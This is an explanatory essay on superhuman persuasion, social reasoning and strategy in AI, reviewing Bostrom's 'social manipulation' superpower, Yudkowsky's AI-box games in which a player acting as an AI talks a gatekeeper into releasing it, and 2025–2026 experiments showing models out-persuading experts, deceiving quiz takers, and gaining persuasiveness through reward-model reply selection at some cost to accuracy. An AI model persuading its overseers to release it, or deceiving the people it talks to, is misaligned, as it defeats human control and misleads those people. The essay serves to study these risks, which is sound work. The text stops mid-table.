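# Persuasion, social reasoning and strategy in superintelligent systems, and what follows for distributing them widely

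## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

A superintelligence is a system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, including dealing with people. The idea is decades old, but its social side has become more pressing since companies began to sell large language models. These programs learn to continue a text by training on enormous amounts of writing, and further training teaches them to hold a conversation. Most of what they do is talk to people. If one became much better at this than any person, whoever decided who could use it would be handing out an unusual kind of power. Some of the people who build these systems expect them to gain this ability and want nearly everyone to have it.

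### Bostrom's definition and his list of superpowers

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1997) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills among those fields, along with wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open what such an intellect consists of and whether it has experiences. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they do many other things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *FAQ* (Bostrom 1998), an online note, uses "greatly outperforms" instead of "much smarter than". This wording is better for testing the claim, because an examiner can observe performance.

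The standard in both texts is the best person in each field. A system that argues better than most salespeople falls well short of that standard, as would one that negotiated better than every living diplomat but could do nothing else.

Bostrom wrote in 2009 that intelligence, as he uses the word, includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. A superintelligence in this sense would be better with people than any person is by definition, so that version of the claim is empty. The version worth testing is that the systems companies actually build would become superhuman with people if they became superhuman at mathematics and programming.

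Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people tend to picture a very clever machine as a very clever nerd. He allowed that the picture may fit an early system, but argued that an AI with strong research skills might build its own social skills, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's sixth chapter. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that the book never settles what intelligence is and uses three quite different conceptions of it. This matters here because skill at AI research and skill with people could turn out to be different things, even if both are called intelligence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the reading-group guide, disputes the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom says that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that the much larger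 increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and he asks whether a superintelligence might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. That doubt seems to apply especially to persuasion, because the result depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

In chapter 6, Bostrom describes an AI's abilities by task because, he wrote, we would have no idea what an AI with a measured IQ of 6,455 could actually do. A system that sufficiently excels at one of these tasks has the corresponding "superpower". There are six: intelligence amplification (making itself or another system smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covers planning, forecasting and setting priorities to reach a distant goal, including against intelligent opponents. Social manipulation covers modelling how people think and feel, along with rhetoric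 and manipulation in the ordinary sense. With it, a system could recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade a government to take some course of action.

These powers are relative. A system has the social manipulation superpower only if its skill is high compared with that of its rivals and of the people it tries to influence, and Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. If everyone has the same system, then on this definition no one has the superpower. The balance-of-power argument similarly holds that a dangerous advantage disappears when everyone has it. But rivals and targets are different people, so two rivals with equal systems may have no advantage over each other while both remain far more skilled than the person they are talking to.

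### The AI-box games

In the best-known attempt to show that talk alone can defeat a determined person, a human played the AI. People kept telling Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, that developers could contain a dangerous system by sealing it in a computer, or "box", with only a text channel to the outside. He answered that the system would persuade someone to release it, and they said they could always refuse. In 2002 he offered to play the AI himself.

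One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in private for at least two hours. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account by a later player, says the AI wins if the gatekeeper types "you are out". Yudkowsky lists the other rules on his website. The AI player may lie and may make threats within the story, but may not offer money or anything else real, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words by accident does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer or a week to think, the AI player can declare that the cure has been provided or the week has passed. If the AI stays in the box, its player pays the gatekeeper a small sum, which was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Neither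 player may reveal what was said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules down after the second game. In the first two games, the players had agreed only to the secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

By his account, he won both games he played in 2002, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. He later played three more, after people began offering to pay him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won the first of those, lost the next two, and then stopped playing.

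Three wins in five would be striking for a human who is only pretending to be a superior mind, but nobody outside the games can check what happened in them. Without transcripts, readers cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an overwhelming argument, got tired, or thought that a release would teach other people a useful lesson. Yudkowsky kept the games secret to stop readers from saying that they would have resisted the particular argument he used. The players also selected themselves. His policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. That should produce stubborn gatekeepers, but it draws them from the small circle of people who followed such debates closely.

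The stakes seem to have mattered as well. Yudkowsky never lost a game played for small stakes, and both his defeats came when letting him out would have cost the gatekeeper a large sum. The gatekeeper who lost the third game wrote afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and that he would bet against Yudkowsky beating anyone with a real outside motive to win. One person who let the AI out still favours boxing, so agreeing to release it did not require a change of mind on that question. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do support a smaller claim, that a person who says no words could move them may be wrong, at least when little is at stake.

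### What industry leaders have predicted

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in a post of 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Bostrom's definition, by contrast, requires a system to have both the social and the scientific abilities by the time it counts as superintelligent. If Altman is right, the question of persuasion can't be put off until a superintelligence exists, because a system that is unremarkable at physics and already widely sold could become superhumanly persuasive first. He did not say what would count as superhuman persuasion, which makes his prediction hard to test.

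Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, went further on 19 October 2026. "So many people are going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences", he wrote, adding that he might be one of them. The term "one-shot" comes from video games, where it means to beat an opponent with a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that he named no system and gave no evidence. His remark is therefore evidence only of what one well-placed person fears. Musk also did not explain whether being one-shotted means accepting a misleading argument on the spot, making a decision one would otherwise have refused to make, or having an unusually convincing conversation, which would each need a different test.

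Altman also wants such systems everywhere. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described his most likely story of how the world gets better: "we put a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody". Yet according to the episode's summary, he worries more about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has proposed a similar plan for distributing superintelligence.

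In such plans, wide distribution means making a system available to most people and organisations. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people use it there (hosted access), which allows the developer to monitor, alter or withdraw it. Alternatively, the developer can release the model's parameters (open weights), so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

### Four abilities that are easy to run together

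Bostrom's "social manipulation" bundles several skills that a test has to separate. The sale of a house shows the differences.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. For example, a home seller might persuade a hesitant buyer to raise her offer by showing her the low heating bills. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can inspect, such as inventing a second bidder to hurry the buyer. This could raise the offer by the same amount, so we can't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation by measuring only how much someone changes.

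Social reasoning is working out what others know, want, feel and will do, and using that knowledge. For example, a house seller notices that a buyer keeps asking about the local school, guesses that she has to move before September, and mentions that the house is free in August. Theory of mind is the part of social reasoning that attributes intentions and beliefs, including false beliefs, to other people. The seller uses it when he realises that the buyer wrongly thinks the new roof is old. Strategic reasoning is choosing actions based on how others will respond, over one move or many. The seller asks for more than the house is worth to him because he expects the buyer to bargain.

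Each of the four abilities can exist without the others, so a high score on one is weak evidence of the rest. A good leaflet can persuade people its author knows nothing about, and a chess player can reason strategically without speaking. Someone can also understand the people around them very well but be too shy to make use of it.

### Levels of ability, and the several meanings of "superhuman"

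A claim that a system is very persuasive needs a comparison. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, offers a crude but usable scale with four levels. The first is the median person. The second is the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation. The third is the best human. Linch's examples include top comedians at comedy, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, and Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political talk, though tests have to use the best living human instead. The fourth is beyond any human, meaningfully better than the best in several important respects. The same scale would work for social or strategic reasoning.

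The third step is the hardest because nobody is the best at all of these things. A system would have to be compared with a different champion in each field, and few champions take part in experiments. A test against hired debaters compares the system with very good people, but doesn't show how much better the best people are. The result also depends on elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do at its best. A carelessly prompted model may be rated a level too low.

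"Superhuman" has several meanings. The narrowest is that the system does better than a person in each conversation. Researchers usually measure this by the persuasive effect, which is the average shift in agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with a control group, in percentage points (pp). But a system may also be cheaper or faster than a person, or able to hold many conversations at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a canvasser moves each listener by 6 pp and talks to 30 people a day, while a system moves each listener by 3 pp and talks to 100,000. The canvasser is twice as persuasive per conversation, but the system's effects add up to 300,000 points over the day, compared with the canvasser's 180, if the effects last equally long and no listener appears twice.

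Bostrom's book allows for something similar by distinguishing speed superintelligence (a mind much faster than ours), collective superintelligence (many lesser minds that achieve more together) and quality superintelligence (a mind better than ours). A system with only professional skill in each conversation would not meet his 1998 definition, however many copies were running. It could still outdo every human campaign on cost and reach, and wide distribution increases the number of copies running.

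In October 2026 Linch rated current AI systems between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include mass campaigns, relationship-building and deception, even though Hackenburg and colleagues had found earlier that year that leading models beat expert persuaders in controlled conversations. That autumn, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's model Claude. In November the news site Common Dreams reported that the claim remained unverified. The same article quoted a forecast by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence "is arriving".

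## Testing a system against the best human persuaders

Each AI-box game produced a single yes or no, with nothing to compare it to. A persuasion experiment instead averages results over many people. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement, talk with a persuader who argues for it, and then rate it again. The researchers choose the rest of the design, and their choices can make the same system look mediocre or better than a world champion.

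### The choices behind the result

People's answers change between two ratings even when nobody has argued with them. Some reconsider when they see the question again, and others click on a slightly different number. Researchers therefore subtract the change in a control group that nobody tries to persuade. If that group only answers the question twice, the result also includes any effect of spending a quarter of an hour in conversation. An active control removes that effect by giving the control group a chat about something unrelated. Suppose agreement rises by 15 percentage points among people who talked to a persuader and by 2 in the active control group. The persuasive effect is then 13 percentage points.

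A contest between a system and a human needs a control group. Without one, researchers can compare the two scores but can't tell whether the winner persuaded people or just put them off less than its rival did.

Most researchers measure an opinion, which a participant can change without giving anything up. Others measure behavior. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had participants choose one of five books and counted how many took a sponsored one. Random choice would give 20%, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across experimental conditions. These figures are shares of participants, a different unit from an average shift in agreement.

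A system that outperforms people who sign up for online surveys has beaten the median person at most. Effort matters as well as skill, because an amateur with nothing to gain may type one line and wait for the time to run out. Researchers can correct for this by paying persuaders for results, giving them time to prepare, and letting them practise or choose their topics. Limiting a model to two sentences puts it at a similar disadvantage.

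A single message tests writing, whereas a conversation also tests how well the persuader answers a particular listener's objections. A rating taken straight after the conversation captures only the immediate effect. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in experiments with partisan chatbots, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author on those experiments, said that effects lasting even a month are comparatively rare in social science.

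### The 2026 contest with expert persuaders

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made an unusual effort to give the human persuaders a fair chance. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and registered its planned analyses before collecting the data.

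In the opinion experiments, each participant rated one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched participants with a human persuader, an AI persuader or the active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. They exchanged messages for two to ten turns, over a median of 14 minutes, then rated the statement again. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to give people plenty of information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

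The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
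| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The last two figures in each row add up to AI's own effect, about 12.9 percentage points. Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

The researchers found the tournament winners by having 1,154 ordinary people compete in 9,475 conversations over four rounds, then inviting roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which statements they expected to argue most persuasively, and the other human groups then argued those statements. Tournament winners and debaters could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the better they did relative to the AI. The debaters earned about £159 each from these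 bonuses.

Selection and training clearly helped, since the debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random laypeople did. But the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, which is a larger gap. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and still did no better than the debaters, though their experience is in raising money, not arguing about policy.

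To help the debaters catch up, the researchers then brought 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and reread their old conversations with notes on how far each had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made about 50% more factual claims. Their result was 9.7 percentage points above the control group's, the best of any human group, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

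The coached debaters were 4.1 pp behind the AI in the same experiment, compared with 6.0 pp before coaching. (The 4.6 pp in the table pools several experiments.) They matched the AI only when the researchers also limited it to human message length and typing speed. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap. That seems too strong, because the test shows only that eight hours of coaching did not close it.

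An average could also hide a few people who are as good as the AI, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of 275 persuaders. None of these estimates was above the AI's. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 pp, 4.0 points below the AI's. These individual estimates are rough, because each debater held only about 18 conversations before coaching, and the method moves each person's score towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters had two each) were above the AI's by a margin that would ordinarily count as significant. If everyone were exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would be that far above it by chance.

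### What a shift in percentage points means

A persuasive effect of 12.9 pp is the average shift in listeners' positions, not the percentage of listeners the AI converted. If 100 people all start at 45, slightly on the opposing side of the midpoint, and each moves up by 12.9 points, they all end at 57.9 and have all changed sides. If they all start at 20, the same shift takes them to 32.9 and nobody changes sides. The average would also be about the same if 26 people moved by 50 points each and the other 74 did not move, so we can't tell from the average alone how many people moved or changed sides.

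The mistake is easy to make with the voter experiments that Vanguard describes, because the size of the shift happened to be close to the share of people who changed their stated vote. Chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and about one American participant in 25 changed their stated vote. In Canada and Poland, the shift was up to ten points, and about one participant in ten changed. But the same shift would have changed more votes if more voters had been near the midpoint. Rand also cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

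The AI moved people 12.9 percentage points on average and random laypeople moved them 4.7, so the AI's effect was about 2.7 times as large as the laypeople's. It was about 1.6 times as large as the debaters'. Both the percentage-point leads and these ratios compare average shifts, so they don't give the chance that the AI would win a given argument.

Participants' initial agreement also affects the measured gap, because someone who already rates a statement at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people who began at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. A study whose participants mostly agree from the start would therefore show a smaller gap between AI and people, even with the same persuaders.

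### The donation experiment

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions, and raising donations was the canvassers' job. AppcoUK, the British fundraising firm that employed them, had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, and then chose how much of a £1 study bonus to give to the charity. The researchers had instructed Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

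One percentage point equals one penny. Participants gave 21.3p more on average after talking to Claude than after the control conversation, and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7p. The paper's abstract describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, but dividing 21.3p by 6.6p gives 3.2. The ratio is less certain than the difference because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p.

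The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, not three times as high. Much of Claude's lead came from larger gifts, since donors who talked to Claude gave about 13p more on average.

The sums were also much smaller than in real fundraising. AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of £36.50 each, while people in the experiment could give at most £1, from money they had just received. A canvasser paid £140 an hour who held six of these conversations an hour would have raised about 40p an hour more than no appeal at all. Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. This is a fair objection to the headline, but the experiment does show that the AI's lead extends to choices that cost people money, even if very little.

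### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited the participants back, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The original effect was roughly a shift from 45 to 58, and the remaining effect was roughly a shift from 45 to 47. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 pp to 1.5 pp.

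The data are too imprecise to show that the AI's arguments last longer, even though the AI kept about a seventh of its effect and the humans kept about a twentieth. If the human persuaders had also kept a seventh, their remaining effect would have been about 1 pp, well within the margin of error around the measured 0.4 pp. The AI may have had a larger remaining effect simply because it started with a larger one.

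The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. But about as many people returned from the AI conversations as from the human ones, and the AI's lead remained after corrections for those who did not. An old worry about such experiments is that participants only say what they think the researchers want to hear. The small effect after ten months helps to answer this worry, because politeness of that kind should not last that long.

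The donation effect was no longer detectable about four and a half months later. When participants received another £1, those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4p more than those who had talked to a canvasser, a difference well within the margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical importance of AI persuasion may therefore depend on how often people talk to these systems, but they did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

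### Why earlier comparisons came out nearer parity

A year earlier, AI and human persuaders seemed about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a Hedges' g of 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically spread by 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, a g of 0.02 would be half a point.

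The average combined very different comparisons. In seven of the twelve, people read one fixed message, so the AI could not respond to them. Five of the twelve used the older models GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, AI did much better in conversations than with single messages. But they warn that so many factors can fit twelve results by accident, and the same calculation put the GPT-3 models ahead of GPT-4. The analysis gives some reason to think that format matters, but it is poor evidence about anything else.

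Two of the pooled studies show how a test's design can shrink the lead. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned the topic and the side, then measured how far each participant moved towards the opponent's side on a five-point scale. When GPT-4 had no personal information about the participant, its odds of producing greater agreement were 21.9% higher than a human opponent's. The confidence interval ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher, so the result is consistent with anything from a modest human lead to a large AI lead, and does not show that the two were equally persuasive.

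Other features of the design probably made GPT-4 less persuasive. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, while its human opponents wrote more. Participants also had to argue for their assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up more attached to it than before. The study had no control group that skipped the debate, so the results mainly show which opponent did better against this resistance.

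Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds than a human without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1), not that it persuaded 81.2% more people. A simpler analysis, which Salvi and colleagues consider less suitable for five-point answers, put GPT-4's lead at 0.36 points on the scale from 1 to 5. That is very roughly 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, close to the 8.2 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues later found against random laypeople, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

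The original paper attributed GPT-4's success to the personal information it had about the listener. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the information was not statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04 as first reported). GPT-4 with the information was still more persuasive than people, but this experiment cannot show that the information was the reason.

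The other study gave both sides a financial stake in the outcome. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) used a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had to argue for, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

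These percentages also need to be compared with a control group, because they include people who would have chosen that answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55.1%, a drop of about 15 percentage points. Human persuaders lowered it by about 8 points. When both argued for the right answers, Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points and the humans by about 8. Claude was therefore better than people at both honest persuasion and deception, with a wider lead in deception. That lead may be wider partly because the quiz was easy, and people who already know most of the answers have little room to improve.

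Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust it. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed Claude less often on later questions, and the researchers did not find this reaction with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly ahead of the human persuaders overall but deceived quiz takers more often than they did, although the researchers had to use the human persuaders from the first experiment for this comparison. Liu and colleagues found a real but smaller lead in a setting where the persuader could lose the quiz taker's trust. The 2026 participants could also talk to several persuaders, but a false claim in one conversation did not count against the same partner in the next.

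### Which level the evidence reaches

The 2026 experiments are the best available test of this kind, but they covered only a narrow form of persuasion. Participants were online volunteers paid about £12 an hour, and many took part more than once. The AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in nearly every subgroup the researchers checked, but people who would never sign up may respond differently. The persuaders were also strangers, whereas a friend or family doctor starts with trust that an AI in a study does not have.

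The conversations also took place entirely in text, which removed voice, appearance and presence. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared passages or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them down. Outside researchers can check the data and the analysis code, but they can read only 24 of the conversations because the UK AI Security Institute does not release the rest. Turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

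On the four-level scale, the AI is clearly above the median person. It also outperformed the professionals in the test, both at changing opinions and at their own job of raising money, though the sums were very small. This is strong evidence that AI has reached the second level in typed conversations with strangers.

It is less certain whether the AI has passed the third level, the best human. The study included world champions, but in competitive debate, where they have to convince judges who know the rules. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Yet the human persuaders within each group differed surprisingly little, typically by less than a point, and the AI was several points ahead of the best group, so anyone who could beat it in this format would have to be far outside the range of the people in the study. AI has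 therefore probably reached the third level for a quarter-hour typed argument about policy, although no one has tested it against the best living persuader. The experiments did not test skills such as building relationships or running a campaign, so they cannot show whether it has reached the fourth level.

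## Finding what makes a system persuasive

The AI persuaders beat experts in typed conversations, but who else can have such a persuasive system depends on what made these ones persuasive. If it was mainly their size, only companies that can afford enormous models would have one, whereas if it was a paragraph of instructions, anyone with a chatbot could.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made the most thorough attempt to separate the possible causes of persuasiveness. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it received personal data about the listener. If two versions differ in only one of these respects,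 a reliable gap between their average effects comes from that difference. The paper reports 76,977 participants, while Simon gives more than 42,000, probably because many people took part more than once.

### Model size

Comparing commercial models does not isolate the effect of size well, because each company further trains its models by undisclosed methods. The team therefore gave the same conversational training to open-weight models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured size by the computation used in the models' original training. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a persuasive effect 1.8 percentage points larger. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the increase was 1.6 points. Among commercial models alone it was 0.3 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include a small decline.

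Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show that post-training (the training a company adds to a finished language model) can matter more than size. They were probably the same size, but the version of March 2025 had different post-training and was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the version of August 2024. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to get the same gain from size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so it is unclear which part of the post-training made the difference.

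Results from newer models are consistent with this. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran one experiment in August 2025 and another in November. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive both times and xAI's Grok was generally the least, even though the second experiment used newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability are making models more persuasive. Their design can't separate the effect of capability from that of how each company trains its models, but the ranking follows the company so closely that training seems to matter.

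### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, to persuade. One method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised their persuasive effect by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. The team trained GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how much the listener's opinion had changed. It learned to predict this change from the conversation so far and a possible next reply. Whenever a listener sent a message, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored each one, and the listener saw only the reply with the highest score. Llama's own parameters stayed the same.

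This raised the two models' persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points on average. The small Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. Since a model of that size can run on a laptop, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. But the small model relied on a judge, GPT-4o, which is far larger. The team trained the judge through OpenAI's service, and it needed tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. Someone working entirely on a laptop would need a small judge too, and the team did not test one.

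Commercial models gained much less, about 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts resemble one another, which leaves the judge little to choose between. They also think their method understates how much selection can help, because all the drafts followed the same instructions. A judge that could choose between a story and a statistic might find a better reply.

### Instructions and personal data

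Each model received one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to point out that similar people agreed, or to argue like a politician in Parliament. Models told to provide facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving people 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the version published in *Science*, describes this in its abstract as a 27% gain. Two methods that campaigners regard well, fitting the case to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

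Chen and colleagues tried the same information instruction and found no overall benefit. They measured how much larger the share of people supporting the chatbot's position was than in the control group, rather than shifts on a scale. GPT-5 won over an extra 20.4% of listeners with a plain instruction and 11.0% with the information instruction. GPT-4.1 dropped less, from 17.1% to 12.7%. The paper reports that the instruction helped Claude and Grok, but the gain for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.7 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The instruction is therefore less reliable than the 2025 study suggested.

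Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while urging the listener to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this association as causal. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition once the listener has started to agree. The model rated how prominent sources and numbers were, not how many factual claims the chatbot made.

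Personal data made surprisingly little difference. Some of the 2025 models received the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and others were trained to use those along with details such as age, education and party. These methods added 0.4 percentage points on average, and none added more than one. This agrees with the corrected result of the GPT-4 debate experiment. Every chatbot could also learn from what the person typed, so the comparison measures only the added benefit of supplying this information. It is weak evidence about how persuasive an assistant would be after talking to someone daily for a year.

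### Conversation and claim density

Some participants read a 200-word message from an AI instead of talking to one. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 percentage points with GPT-4o (a 41% larger effect) and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5 (52% larger). Some of that advantage may come from answering the listener's objections. But a conversation of seven exchanges can also contain far more material than a 200-word message, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replying.

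The number of fact-checkable claims a system makes seems to matter a great deal to how persuasive it is. Hackenburg and colleagues counted these claims in each conversation, a measure called claim density. Instructions that produced more claims generally had larger persuasive effects, by about 0.3 percentage points per extra claim. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects that the researchers' changes produced, and 75% among commercial models.

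The reward model's effect doesn't fit this explanation well. With it, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the models gained. If that rate applies here, most of the improvement came from choosing better replies.

The contest with expert persuaders provided a more direct test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the current version of that work, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while the constrained version took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, like the debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points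 either way. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89).

The constraint changed length, speed and claims together, so its effect can't be attributed to claims alone. Listeners' ratings give some support to the view that claims were responsible. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. In a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

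But the tie also raises a problem for the theory. After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more claims per conversation, but that was an increase of only 1.6, which implies that they ended up with fewer than five. They still matched an AI that made 12. Either their claims were better chosen or better placed, or people have some other advantage that the AI makes up for by making more claims.

### When persuasion costs accuracy

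An AI fact-checker with web access, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues to be more accurate than not. Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
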